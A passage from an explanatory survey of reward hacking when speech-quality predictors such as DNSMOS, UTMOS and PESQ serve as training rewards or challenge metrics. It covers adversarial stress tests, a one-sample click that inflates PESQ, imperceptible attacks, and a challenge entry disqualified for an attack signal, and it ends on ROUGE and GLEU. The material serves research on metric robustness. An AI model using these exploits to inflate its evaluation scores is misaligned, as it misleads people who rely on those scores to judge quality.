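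DNSMOS rose on every test. On real recordings, it went from 3.26 to 3.37 for UniSE and from 2.60 to 3.22 for GenSE. A second test set was scored with personalised DNSMOS, a variant for recordings in which one particular speaker matters, and GenSE's score on speakerphone recordings went from 2.96 to 4.36. Berdoz and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains extend to metrics outside the reward, but a variant of DNSMOS is not a very independent check. Their tables don't include WER or UTMOS for the finished systems, although both were in the reward.

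For the listening test, they trained four versions of UniSE, one with the combined reward and one with each single metric. In each trial, a listener heard a noisy recording and two cleaned versions of it, and had to choose one. The versions came at random from the four trained systems and the original UniSE. As in the Korean call-centre experiment, the votes produce Elo ratings:

| Reward | Elo rating | Wins against the original UniSE (%) |
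|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS, WER and UTMOS | 1571 | 71.4 |
| WER only | 1541 | 40.0 |
| UTMOS only | 1494 | 51.7 |
| None (original UniSE) | 1476 | – |
| DNSMOS only | 1335 | 33.3 |

Berdoz and colleagues conclude that listeners prefer the combined reward to any single metric, and that it avoids reward hacking. There are too few votes to support such a general conclusion. Twenty-one people judged ten recordings each, giving 210 votes for ten possible pairs of systems, or 21 per pair on average.

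The percentages show that the votes were also unevenly distributed across pairs. The combined reward beat the WER reward 52.5% of the time, which needs at least 40 votes (21 wins). The WER reward beat the UTMOS reward 61.0% of the time, which needs at least 41, and the 51.7% in the table needs at least 29. These three pairs account for at least 110 votes. That leaves at most 100, an average of about 14 each, for the other seven pairs, which include every comparison with the DNSMOS-only version.

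The 71.4% for the combined reward could thus be 10 wins out of 14, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in eleven. With 210 evenly distributed votes, the difference between two Elo ratings would have a standard error of nearly 50 points. The combined reward's 30-point lead over the WER reward could easily be due to chance, and its 95-point lead over the original UniSE is only suggestive. The DNSMOS-only version is 141 points below the original and 236 below the combined version. These gaps are better evidence that rewarding DNSMOS alone does harm, though they depend on the pairs with the fewest votes.

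The WER-only version lost to the original UniSE in direct comparisons but has a higher rating, which is another sign of sparse data. The paper's text also disagrees with its table on win rates against the original. The text gives 37% for the DNSMOS-only version and 55% for the UTMOS-only version, while the table gives 33.3% and 51.7%. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking.

### Why DNSMOS may have failed

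Berdoz and colleagues suggest that DNSMOS measures noise suppression and that a system can inflate its score superficially. They argue that UTMOS was trained on human ratings and that its score is harder to raise without making speech more natural.

Training on human ratings can't explain the difference, because DNSMOS and NISQA were trained on them too, and Alavi and Williamson found NISQA the easiest of four predictors to fool. UTMOS was the hardest to fool in their tests, which supports part of the explanation. But Huang and Toda showed that UTMOS can still give badly degraded audio a high score.

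The kind of speech each predictor was trained on may matter more. DNSMOS was trained mainly on the output of noise-removal systems, which typically leave some noise behind or damage the speech. UniSE generates new speech from audio tokens, so its faults may be closer to a synthesiser's, such as an unnatural voice or a slurred word. UTMOS was trained on synthetic and converted voices, which presumably contain more faults of this type. If this explanation is right, a DNSMOS reward should do less harm to a noise remover that uses masks than to UniSE. Nobody has tested this by training both kinds of system with a DNSMOS reward and asking listeners to compare them.

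Another reason may be that DNSMOS and UTMOS receive only the processed audio, so a fluent sentence can score well even if it isn't what the speaker said. A noise remover that generates speech can invent or replace words, and a WER reward discourages this. That would fit the good rating of the WER-only version, but checking it would require WER figures for all five versions.

### Predictors as rewards for speech synthesis

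Recent work gives little support for using UTMOS as a reward even in speech synthesis, which it was built for. *The limits of reference-free speech quality metrics* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem for reference-free metrics, which need no clean recording. Alavi and Williamson summarise its finding as reward hacking: the optimised score rises while the results from an independent panel get worse.

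Weak agreement with listeners is a likely cause. Minixhofer and colleagues compared 16 metrics on modern synthesisers, and only their own correlated above 0.5 with listeners in every type of speech tested. Those correlations measure how well a metric ranks whole systems, whereas reinforcement learning has to compare individual clips of the same sentence.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSRM*, tested this more directly. They paired recordings of the same text, mostly from different synthesisers, and checked whether each metric preferred the better one:

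| Judge | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| UTMOS | 50.2 |
| DNSMOS | 49.8 |
| Speaker similarity | 48.0 |
| WER | 59.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7 |
| UniSRM | 65.1 |

On these pairs, UTMOS and DNSMOS did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. WER did better, although it doesn't measure sound quality. If the same held for several samples from one synthesiser, GRPO with a UTMOS reward would favour clips almost at random with respect to listeners' preferences. But samples from one policy differ in other ways than clips from separate systems, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

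Wang, Yang and their co-workers trained UniSRM, a reward model that writes out scores for pronunciation, speaker similarity, expression and sound quality before choosing the better of two clips. Its training labels came mainly from Gemini, not from listeners. For the test set, people checked Gemini's choices, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the majority agreed with Gemini. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases where Gemini and listeners disagree, which gives a model trained on Gemini's labels an advantage. UniSRM still chose wrongly about a third of the time.

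Small differences in quality are especially hard to judge. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) describes a reward model whose training accounts for the size of the MOS gap between two clips. This made the model better at distinguishing clips of similar quality, which matters when all of a policy's samples are good.

### A reward model trained on expert ratings

Meta's generative speech reward model (GSRM) relies much more on human ratings. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) collected 31,000 expert ratings of synthetic conversations. The raters scored how human the voice sounded overall, along with qualities such as intonation, pacing and whether the emotion suited the context.

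To create the training examples for GSRM, a program located every vowel and measured its pitch, loudness and length. GPT-4o then used these measurements and the transcript, but not the sound, to describe the strengths and weaknesses of each utterance. Next, it wrote an explanation connecting those descriptions with the experts' ratings. GSRM, a speech model, learned from these examples to produce the descriptions, explanation and ratings from the audio alone. In use, it does this 16 times for each clip and averages the ratings.

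The tests measured how well each predictor's scores correlated with ratings of how human a voice sounded. One set of conversations came from the synthesiser that had supplied the training data, and the other from a different speech model:

| Predictor | Same synthesiser | Different speech model |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | −0.17 | 0.16 |
| UTMOSv2, a later version of UTMOS | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Best direct predictor trained on the same ratings | 0.38 | 0.24 |
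| GSRM | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Half the raters against the other half | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On the first set, NISQA and UTMOSv2 tended to give higher scores to the voices that people found less human. Most of the improvement there came from the new ratings, since a network that predicts the score directly did nearly as well as GSRM. On the second set, GSRM was far ahead. The second result matters more for reinforcement learning, because training changes the policy, which then produces speech unlike the reward model's training data. Pitch was the most important acoustic measurement, and removing it lowered the correlation on the second set by more than 0.12.

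Shen and colleagues say that GSRM approaches the consistency of human raters and treat the figures of 0.53 as an upper limit. The true limit is higher. Those figures compare two small groups of raters, while GSRM's scores are compared with the average of everyone, which is more stable. A standard formula estimates the reliability of the full average from the correlation r between its halves:

2r / (1 + r) = 2 × 0.53 / 1.53 = 0.69

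A perfect predictor would have a correlation of about √0.69, or 0.83, with that average. GSRM's 0.47 is clearly better than the other predictors' correlations, but its errors are still large enough for a policy to exploit.

Shen and colleagues nevertheless got good results when they used GSRM to train a conversational speech model. The model answered 9,200 spoken prompts, and GSRM's scores for the voice and the wording together formed the reward. People then compared its answers to new prompts with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

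| Quality | New model better (%) | Old model better (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 74 | 18 | 8 |
| Pacing | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Intonation | 66 | 16 | 18 |
| Overall naturalness | 82 | 12 | 6 |

All of these percentages are even, which suggests the test used about 50 prompts. Naturalness would then have 41 wins and 6 losses, a difference far too large to be chance. Unlike the Korean voice trained on CER, this one improved in intonation.

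The comparison doesn't show which part of the reward made the new model sound more natural. GSRM also scored the wording for spontaneity and attention to context, so some of the improvement may have come from what the model said. Playing listeners the same sentences in the old and new voices would separate the effect of the wording from that of the voice. A reward learned from people's speech or ratings can still be exploited, as the drawn-out synthetic speech for older listeners showed, so a longer training run would also be informative.

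## Stress tests that search for flaws in quality metrics

Reinforcement learning may take thousands of updates to expose a flaw in the reward, or may never expose it. In a stress test, researchers look for the flaw directly. They change a clip step by step to raise its score on a metric, then check the result with other metrics and, ideally, with listeners. If the score has risen a lot and nothing else has improved, they have found audio that the metric scores too highly.

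Most of these searches maximise something like

M(x + z) − λ D(x + z, x)

where M is the metric, x is the original clip, z is the signal added to it, D is a distance between the two versions and λ sets how much that distance counts. If M is a neural network, its gradient gives the best direction of change for every audio sample. Researchers call such a search an attack, even when they are attacking their own system.

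A single overrated clip proves that a high score doesn't guarantee good quality, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a clip. An attack can set each of the 48,000 samples in a three-second clip separately and start over for the next clip, while a noise remover has to process every recording with the same parameters. Ordinary training also usually includes other losses or a KL penalty. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a metric is sound, because a stronger search might succeed.

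### A noise remover trained only on PESQ

In the PESQetarian study, de Oliveira and colleagues ran the search on a whole network instead of on single clips. They trained the same noise remover, with about 30 million parameters, on three losses: MSE, the differentiable version of PESQ, and a loss that raised PESQ while lowering SI-SDR. The third loss pushed the network to damage the audio in any way that PESQ does not penalize. They named the network trained on PESQ alone the PESQetarian.

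| Measure | Untreated recordings | Trained on MSE | PESQetarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| SI-SDR (dB) | 8.4 | 18.8 | −19.8 |
| ESTOI | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| DNSMOS | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| WER (%) | 8.3 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

An SI-SDR of −19.8 decibels means that the distortion has about 95 times as much energy as the speech. Most of the damage affects sound quality rather than the words, since ESTOI is higher than for the untreated recordings and WER is almost the same. Intelligibility tests alone would therefore not have exposed the PESQetarian's flaws. POLQA, the ITU's replacement for PESQ, gives it a very low score, but could rate only 56% of the clips because it needs about three seconds of speech.

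Ten audio experts then rated ten recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. For each recording, they heard the output of all three networks, the noisy original and the clean speech, without knowing which was which. The MSE network scored highest of the three networks. The other two scored below the noisy original, and the PESQetarian scored lowest, probably because it adds high-pitched artefacts.

This failure occurred in a network trained with the gradient of a differentiable version of PESQ, without reinforcement learning. A policy gradient method with PESQ as the only reward would favour the same artefacts if they ever appeared in its samples.

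De Oliveira and colleagues also adjusted the samples of six noisy clips directly, without a network, to raise their PESQ scores, taking 25,000 steps for each clip. The search did not arrive at the clean recordings, although PESQ used them as references and they would have earned the highest possible score. Average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and SI-SDR from 8.5 to 0.5 decibels. In an informal check, the clips contained distortion, and their noise was louder than before.

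The differentiable version of PESQ rose to 4.40, further than real PESQ. For some clips, real PESQ eventually began to fall while the differentiable version was still improving. The search had started to exploit small differences between the two versions, as well as flaws in PESQ itself.

### How one click upsets PESQ

The network trained to raise PESQ and lower SI-SDR exploited a stranger flaw by starting every clip with a click so loud that the speech after it was inaudible. Before the listening test, the researchers had to cut the first half-second from every clip and filter out the lowest frequencies.

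To test whether the click alone was enough to raise PESQ, they replaced only the first sample of each noisy test recording with a large constant. The best value was typically 666, whereas samples normally lie between −1 and 1. This removed no noise but raised average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard for this test set in June 2024.

The flaw is in level alignment, where PESQ brings both recordings to the same loudness. PESQ estimates each recording's level from the sum of its squared samples. A three-second clip of 48,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05 has a sum of squares of 48,000 × 0.0025 = 120. The click adds 666², or about 444,000. PESQ therefore greatly overestimates the level of the processed recording and, as a result, greatly underestimates the disturbance.

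The click itself ought to count as a huge disturbance, but PESQ misses it because it analyses the audio in short overlapping segments and fades each one in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by zero. An ITU guide to using PESQ recommends half a second of silence before the speech, and the trick works only on recordings that lack this silence.

De Oliveira and colleagues repaired the flaw by estimating the level from the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the length of the clip. A single extreme value among 48,000 hardly affects a percentile, so the repaired version is essentially immune to the click. Its scores still correlate at 0.973 with those of real PESQ. But the repair doesn't penalise the PESQetarian's artefacts, because the PESQetarian doesn't use the click.

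### PESQ as one loss among several

Engineers rarely train on PESQ alone. De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, tested the more usual practice of adding it to other losses. They compared three versions of one noise remover, SB-SGMSE+, which differ only in the weight of a differentiable PESQ loss. These are the results on recordings similar to the training data:

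| Weight of PESQ | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR (dB) | ESTOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 4.32 | 19.4 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 3.56 | 4.40 | 13.2 | 0.87 |
| High | 3.73 | 4.22 | 7.7 | 0.86 |

POLQA rises slightly and then falls, as expected from the theory of over-optimisation, while SI-SDR falls throughout. A second noise remover, SEMamba, was trained to raise PESQ using a surrogate that was retrained alongside it, as in MetricGAN. This raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42 on familiar kinds of recordings but lowered it from 2.21 to 2.16 on unfamiliar ones. The surrogate had been trained only on the familiar kinds, and its estimates were much less accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

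Twelve audio experts compared pairs of clips in a soundproof booth. They generally preferred the versions trained without a PESQ loss, for both noise-removal models and both sets of recordings. These models are closer to everyday practice than the PESQetarian, and the harm is correspondingly milder. The result also undermines a common way of checking for harm. Many papers report the composite scores CSIG, CBAK and COVL alongside PESQ, but PESQ is the main component of all three.

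Learned quality models cause similar trouble in ordinary training. *Improving Speech Enhancement with Multi-Metric Supervision from Learned Quality Assessment* (2025) describes noise removers trained on real recordings using a quality model's scores. Some began to produce audio that scored high but sounded no better, and training needed an extra term to keep the output within the range the quality model could score reliably.

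### Changes too small to hear

The PESQetarian's faults are obvious to anyone who listens, but an attack on a neural MOS predictor can change the score without audibly changing the sound. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) attacked DNSMOS by adding signals whose peak was at least 30 decibels below the recording's peak. In one example, the attack lowered a clip's scores from 4.06 for speech, 4.16 for background and 3.73 overall to about 1 each.

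Lin and colleagues then played 30 pairs of clips to 35 people and asked whether the clips in each pair were identical. In 21 pairs one clip had been attacked, and the other 9 pairs were identical. Nobody got more than 17 answers right. The researchers compare this with the 15 expected from guessing, but someone who always answered "identical" would get 9, so the totals are hard to interpret. The votes on single pairs are more convincing, because no pair led more than 10 of the 35 people to report a difference, and one of the two pairs that reached 10 was identical.

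Huang and Toda attacked UTMOS in two opposite directions, starting from 30 clean recordings. One attack damaged the speech while keeping its UTMOS score high. When this attack changed the waveform directly, the first step covered the speech in white noise, and the UTMOS score fell sharply. Later steps adjusted the noise until the UTMOS score was high again, although PESQ stayed low.

The second attack tried to lower the score without changing how the speech sounded, and it never fully succeeded. Fourteen listeners rated the originals at 4.46. The setting with the largest effect on UTMOS lowered its score from 4.30 to 1.36, while the listeners still rated those clips at 3.11. The UTMOS scores were far too low, but listeners could hear that something was wrong with the clips. Only the first attack matters for a reward, since a policy is trained to raise its score. Huang and Toda judged the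 damage from that attack using PESQ and their own listening, and left it out of the listening test. PESQ did track the listeners' ratings closely in the second attack, with a correlation of 0.90 on single clips.

### Raising four predictors at once

Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, tested whether audio has to be good to score well on several predictors that each have their own flaws. They used the outputs of seven systems from the URGENT 2026 speech enhancement challenge, six that had reached the listening stage and the organisers' baseline. Without changing the systems, they adjusted the output audio for 500 steps to raise its average score on DNSMOS, NISQA, UTMOS and SCOREQ, while penalising departures from the original output.

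They also ran the search on the baseline's audio with DNSMOS as the only target. With the stronger of their two settings, the baseline's results changed as follows:

| Measure | Original output | Change, all four raised together | Change, only DNSMOS raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | 2.90 | +0.75 | +0.88 |
| NISQA | 2.98 | +2.06 | −0.11 |
| UTMOS | 2.21 | +0.47 | −0.02 |
| SCOREQ | 2.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 |
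| Distill-MOS (not used in the search) | 3.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| PESQ | 2.47 | −0.07 | −0.12 |

All four targeted scores rose for all seven systems. NISQA's average for the baseline reached 5.04, above the highest rating a listener can give. Distill-MOS, a fifth predictor that the search had not used, changed by at most 0.03 for any system. With the weaker setting, the measures that compare the audio with the clean recording also hardly changed, except for recognition accuracy, which varied slightly in both directions.

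The search that targeted DNSMOS alone lowered the other predictors' scores, so the changes that exploited DNSMOS did not also exploit the others. But a search that targets all four predictors can still find changes that score well on all of them. Adding predictors to a reward may therefore make exploitation harder without ruling it out, so combined rewards made only of MOS predictors warrant caution.

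Twelve speech researchers took a MUSHRA test on ten English recordings. One rated the hidden clean version below 90 on half of them and was excluded under ITU's rule, which left 11. The ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

| System and setting | Change in rating | 95% confidence interval | Equivalence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baird", weaker | −0.22 | −2.2 to +1.7 | 1.8 |
| "baird", stronger | −1.20 | −5.0 to +2.6 | 4.3 |
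| "RICK2000", weaker | −0.65 | −2.6 to +1.3 | 2.2 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, but a small test could easily miss a real improvement, so Ochiai and colleagues also calculated equivalence bounds. A bound of 1.8 means that the data rule out, at the 5% level, a true change of more than 1.8 points in either direction. The same listeners rated RICK2000's original output 8.5 points above baird's, so they could hear a difference of that size.

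The bounds describe how other listeners would probably rate these ten recordings. They don't account for variation between recordings, because the analysis averages each listener's ratings over all ten before comparing listeners. Still, a rise of about two points on NISQA's five-point scale should have been obvious to listeners on almost any recording.

The changes would also have affected the ranking. URGENT 2026 ranked 24 entries on 12 automatic measures in four groups and sent the top six to a listening test. If only the baseline's team had used the stronger setting, its entry would have risen from 13th to 6th and taken another team's place in the listening test. With the weaker setting, the baseline would have reached 7th, and RICK2000 would have risen from 6th to 3rd. Raising DNSMOS alone would have left the baseline at 13th or dropped it to 15th, so ranking on several predictors does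 protect against attempts to raise only one.

Ochiai and colleagues calculated these ranks on the public test set, but a hidden test set decided the challenge. They also changed one entry at a time. If every team used the same trick, much of the advantage would disappear, but the scores would no longer be a good measure of quality.

### A challenge that had to change its metric

Something similar happened in the REAL-TSE challenge, a competition held in the summer of 2026. Teams had to extract one person's voice from a recorded conversation, given a separate sample of that voice. The REAL-TSE Challenge (2026) published its rules beforehand. It would rank entries on recognition errors, speaker similarity, the timing of the extracted speech and the overall DNSMOS P.835 score, then average the four ranks to decide final positions.

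Klement, Masuyama and colleagues (2026) at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories noticed that several leaderboard entries had DNSMOS scores above 3.5, although clean studio speech gets only about 3.2. In *Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission*, they then attacked their own system's output on the development recordings, running 200 steps per clip and limiting the added signal to 1% of full scale.

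| Target of the attack | DNSMOS P.835 | Original DNSMOS | Speaker similarity | Recognition errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 3.33 | 0.52 | 37 |
| DNSMOS P.835 | 4.18 | 3.33 | 0.52 | 37 |
| DNSMOS P.835 and speaker similarity | 4.07 | 3.33 | 0.99 | 37 |

The timing score did not change either. The attack needed no tuning. Klement and colleagues describe the added signal as barely perceptible, but they ran no listening test. The score from the original 2020 DNSMOS did not change, even though the same researchers built both versions for the same purpose.

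Klement and colleagues had also used DNSMOS and speaker similarity as losses in ordinary training, with small weights, and heard no benefit. When they repeated the training without these losses, recognition errors stayed at 37% and DNSMOS rose from 2.84 to 2.89. Speaker similarity fell from 0.55 to 0.47, but they heard no significant difference in the voices they compared. Giving speaker similarity too much weight made the system produce sounds resembling the target speaker's voice in background noise when nobody was talking.

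*SLT 2026 REAL-TSE Challenge* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), written by the challenge's organisers, reports that some entries had unusually high DNSMOS P.835 scores but no matching gain on the original DNSMOS. The organisers collected listeners' ratings for the top five entries in each track, and the original DNSMOS agreed with the ratings better than P.835 did. They made the original DNSMOS the official quality metric after teams had submitted their entries. They also disqualified one entry whose team had added an attack signal to raise its DNSMOS and speaker similarity.

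Other teams had used less extreme methods, such as producing two versions of each clip and submitting the one with the better automatic score. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 2, and the rules did not forbid it.

A high score on the replacement metric doesn't guarantee a useful system either. In the official ranking for the offline track, which Klement and colleagues reproduce, the team with the highest score on the original DNSMOS had a recognition error rate of 82.7%, the worst of any team and almost the same as the organisers' baselines. This team finished last among the teams because the ranking also included three other measures.

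### How often an attack succeeds

These attacks differ in strength, starting material and definition of success, so their results can't be used to rank the predictors. Alavi and Williamson used the same attack on four predictors. They trained a small network with GRPO to shift the internal values of the EnCodec codec before the decoder turns them back into sound. The shift has a fixed overall size, and the network learns only from the predictor's scores, as a policy does in reinforcement learning.

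An attack counts as successful if it meets two conditions. The predicted MOS has to rise by more than 0.3, and at least one independent measure has to get clearly worse. Those measures include ESTOI, SI-SDR and the WER of Whisper's transcripts. Alavi and Williamson trained five attackers for each predictor and tested them on 500 clips:

| Predictor | Average success rate (%) | Best attacker (%) | Average rise in score |
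|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 90 | 92 | +0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 21 | 25 | +0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 14 | 20 | +0.12 |
| UTMOS | 6 | 8 | +0.14 |

NISQA also rose most in Ochiai and colleagues' experiment, so it did badly under two quite different attacks. The 6% rate for UTMOS comes from one fairly weak attacker and is not a general measure of safety. Ochiai and colleagues, who used gradients, raised UTMOS by about half a point or more on average for every system.

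The rates depend on which clip the attacked clip is compared with. Passing a clip through EnCodec changes its predicted score even without an attack, by an average of +0.14 for NISQA and −0.10 for SSL-MOS. Comparing the attacked clip with the untouched recording would count this change as part of the attack, so Alavi and Williamson instead use a clip that has passed through the codec without an attack. With the untouched recording as the reference, DNSMOS's rate would be 18% and NISQA's 84%. For one hardened predictor, the codec alone added 0.95 points, and using the untouched recording would have raised its rate from 8% to 31%.

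A stress test also needs more than one attacker. Five attackers that differed only in their random starting values had success rates between 0% and 26% against the same copy of SSL-MOS, and between 0% and 38% against a hardened copy. Someone who trained only one attacker could have concluded that either copy was completely safe, or that the hardened copy was more vulnerable. The differences between published predictors are more reliable, because the lowest success rate against NISQA was 88% and the highest against UTMOS was 8%.

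Many of the successful attacks did little damage. Those against SSL-MOS lowered SI-SDR by about 1 decibel and ESTOI by 0.023 on average, and hardly changed the UTMOS and DNSMOS scores. Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, so we don't know how many clips sounded worse. A high success rate means that the score is easy to raise without improving the audio, which is a problem for a reward, but it doesn't mean that the attacks ruined the audio.

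### Hardening a predictor

An obvious remedy is to retrain the predictor on attacked clips. Lin and colleagues did this with DNSMOS in 2022, training it to give attacked clips the same score as the originals. On new clips, the error caused by the attack fell by more than half. But they had designed those attacks against the old network and did not attack the retrained one, which could have flaws of its own.

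Alavi and Williamson trained a new attacker after each repair. In every round, they collected the successful attacks on SSL-MOS and trained the metric to score each unattacked clip above its attacked version. They also tried a much simpler method that replaced the attacked clips with clips altered by random changes of the same size. A third version learned from attacks made through EnCodec, through a second codec called DAC, and directly on the waveform using gradients.

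| Version of SSL-MOS | Success through EnCodec (%) | Success through DAC (%) | Success on the waveform (%) | Agreement with listeners on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6 | 6.5 | 99.9 | 0.73 |
| After three rounds of EnCodec attacks | 13.7 | 12.7 | 100 | 0.64 |
| After attacks of all three kinds | 8.2 | 1.6 | 84.1 | 0.55 |
| After random changes | 1.9 | 20.0 | 100 | 0.70 |

The last column shows the average correlation between the predictor's and listeners' rankings of systems, over 12 collections of recordings that the predictor was not trained on. Three rounds of attack and repair made SSL-MOS somewhat harder to fool through EnCodec, but the improvement was smaller than the differences between attackers. The EnCodec attack's success rate had been 1.7% after the second round, so the third did not help. Random changes worked at least as well. Both methods made the predictor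 more vulnerable to DAC attacks, and neither protected it against attacks on the waveform.

Hardening also made the predictor less accurate, especially on noisy speech. Alavi and Williamson suggest that a network trained to give altered audio lower scores also gives lower scores to audio that is merely noisy. The version trained on all three kinds of attack resisted the widest range of attacks, but its agreement with listeners fell the most. A reward that is harder to exploit but less accurate at ranking outputs that don't exploit it might not produce a better policy.

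They then trained their small noise remover again, with hardened versions of the predictor as rewards. The first column repeats the results with the original predictor for comparison, and all figures are averages over three runs:

| Change after training | Original predictor | After three rounds of attacks | After random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | +0.26 | +0.27 | +0.33 |
| PESQ | −0.23 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
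| SI-SDR (dB) | −6.1 | −5.8 | −5.7 |
| ESTOI | −0.057 | −0.038 | −0.043 |
| NISQA | +0.34 | +0.30 | +0.47 |

Alavi and Williamson have only thin evidence for concluding from the PESQ results that hardened predictors are safer rewards. PESQ varied so much between runs that the difference between −0.23 and −0.03 is only about 1.6 standard errors, and SI-SDR fell by about 6 decibels whichever predictor supplied the reward. The same number of measures got worse with the original predictor as with the repaired one, so their preregistered prediction failed.

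The experiment didn't include listeners, so it is unclear what the fall in SI-SDR sounded like. The policy could turn 32 frequency bands up or down in every frame, and a change of tone can lower SI-SDR considerably without sounding unpleasant.

The repaired predictor detected the damage done by the policy trained on the original one. It scored that policy's output at 2.77, compared with 3.72 for the noise remover before reinforcement learning. But it gave 3.99 to the policy trained on its own scores, even though that policy had lost almost as much SI-SDR as the first. A second predictor may therefore be more useful for checking a reward than for replacing it.

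### Keeping the metric secret

Ochiai and colleagues recommend that challenge organisers not disclose the predictors they use for ranking, and that nobody evaluate a system with a predictor used to optimise it. The small attacks support this, because an attack on one predictor rarely worked on another. Distill-MOS was unaffected by the changes that fooled four other predictors, and the original DNSMOS was unaffected by those that fooled its successor. In Klement and colleagues' experiment, an attack on the speaker similarity network for English left the similarity score from the network for Chinese at about 0.5.

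However, exploits learned in training can carry over to predictors that weren't used as the reward, since NISQA scores rose for all three of Alavi and Williamson's noise removers even though NISQA was never the reward. Keeping a predictor secret also helps only if people can't query it freely, because the GRPO attacker needed only scores. REAL-TSE allowed each team three entries per track, far too few for that kind of search.

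Wang and colleagues suggest keeping at least one ranking measure hidden or having people audit it. They would also ban teams from optimising the final metrics, and listen to any entry whose scores disagree sharply. Cisco describes stricter rules for a 2025 speech codec challenge. The organisers report no automatic metrics on the blind test set and rely on crowdsourced listeners instead, with a separate test of how well the listeners understand the words.

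That separate test matters because listeners who hear only the processed clip can miss serious errors. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (2025) examined results from the URGENT challenges and found that listeners, like MOS predictors, can overlook speech that a noise remover has invented. The paper recommends adding a measure that compares individual speech sounds in the processed clip with those in the original.

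## Human judgements of text and image systems trained on metrics

Researchers were already training text systems on evaluation metrics in 2016, before most of the speech experiments, and several groups asked people to judge the output. Their results help show whether the gap between metric scores and human opinions is specific to audio.

Text metrics mostly compare a system's output with versions that people wrote:

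- BLEU, for translation, is based on the share of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, that also occur in a reference translation.
- ROUGE, for summaries, measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that both contain in the same order.
- CIDEr, for image captions, measures overlap with several human captions and gives more weight to phrases that few other captions contain.

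### Translations with a higher BLEU score

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a system trained first to predict human translations and then with reinforcement learning. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so Google used a similar score, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU is the number of one- to four-word sequences that the output shares with the reference, divided by the total number of such sequences in whichever text has more.

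Suppose the reference is "please shut the door", which contains ten such sequences. "Please shut the window" shares six of them and scores 0.6. "Please close the door" shares only four and scores 0.4, although it is the translation with the right meaning.

Google kept the original likelihood objective in the loss, with a weight of 0.017. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French, but for English to German it went from 24.67 to 24.60. Google then combined eight English–French models, and people fluent in both languages rated 500 examples from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

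| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

The paper gives three possible reasons why the ratings didn't improve. The test may have been too small, the gain in BLEU may have been too slight for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value. The table allows a rough check. Between the phrase-based and the neural system, ratings rose by 0.18 per BLEU point, so a gain of 0.81 BLEU points should have added about 0.14 to the ratings. If the two systems' ratings for a sentence typically differ by about one point, the average difference over 500 sentences has a standard error of 0.045, so the test would probably have detected a gain of 0.14.

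A mismatch between BLEU and quality is therefore probably part of the explanation. The neural system translated better than the phrase-based one and scored higher on BLEU as a result. Training on GLEU raised the BLEU score without a matching improvement in translation. Google left reinforcement learning out of its later tests on production data because of this result.

### Summaries that scored well and read badly

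A likelihood term made a large difference to summaries of news articles. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained one network on likelihood, one on a ROUGE-L reward and one on both. For each article, the policy gradient compared the score of a randomly sampled summary with a baseline, which was the score of the summary the network produced by always picking the likeliest word.

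Five people then rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which system had written it:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-L reward produced the highest scores and the least readable summaries, which often ended in short, broken sentences. One summary of an article about a motor race included "Lewis Hamilton has" and "The race" as complete sentences in its last lines. It had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, against 42 for the likelihood-trained network's summary of the same article. A fragment can add matching words, and ROUGE doesn't measure whether sentences are complete.

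The likelihood term fixed this because a network that predicts human-written text gives broken sentences a low probability. But the combined training raised ROUGE-L by only 1.4 points, compared with 3.6 for the reward alone. It may have protected readability partly by optimising the metric less, which a shorter run on the reward alone could have tested. The rise in readability from 6.76 to 7.04 is also far less certain than the fall to 4.18. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points, the rise is about two standard errors, and ratings of the same article are not independent.

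Readable summaries can still be wrong. In the same example, the combined system described the driver Jenson Button as somebody's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", a claim the article doesn't support.

### Captions trained on different metrics

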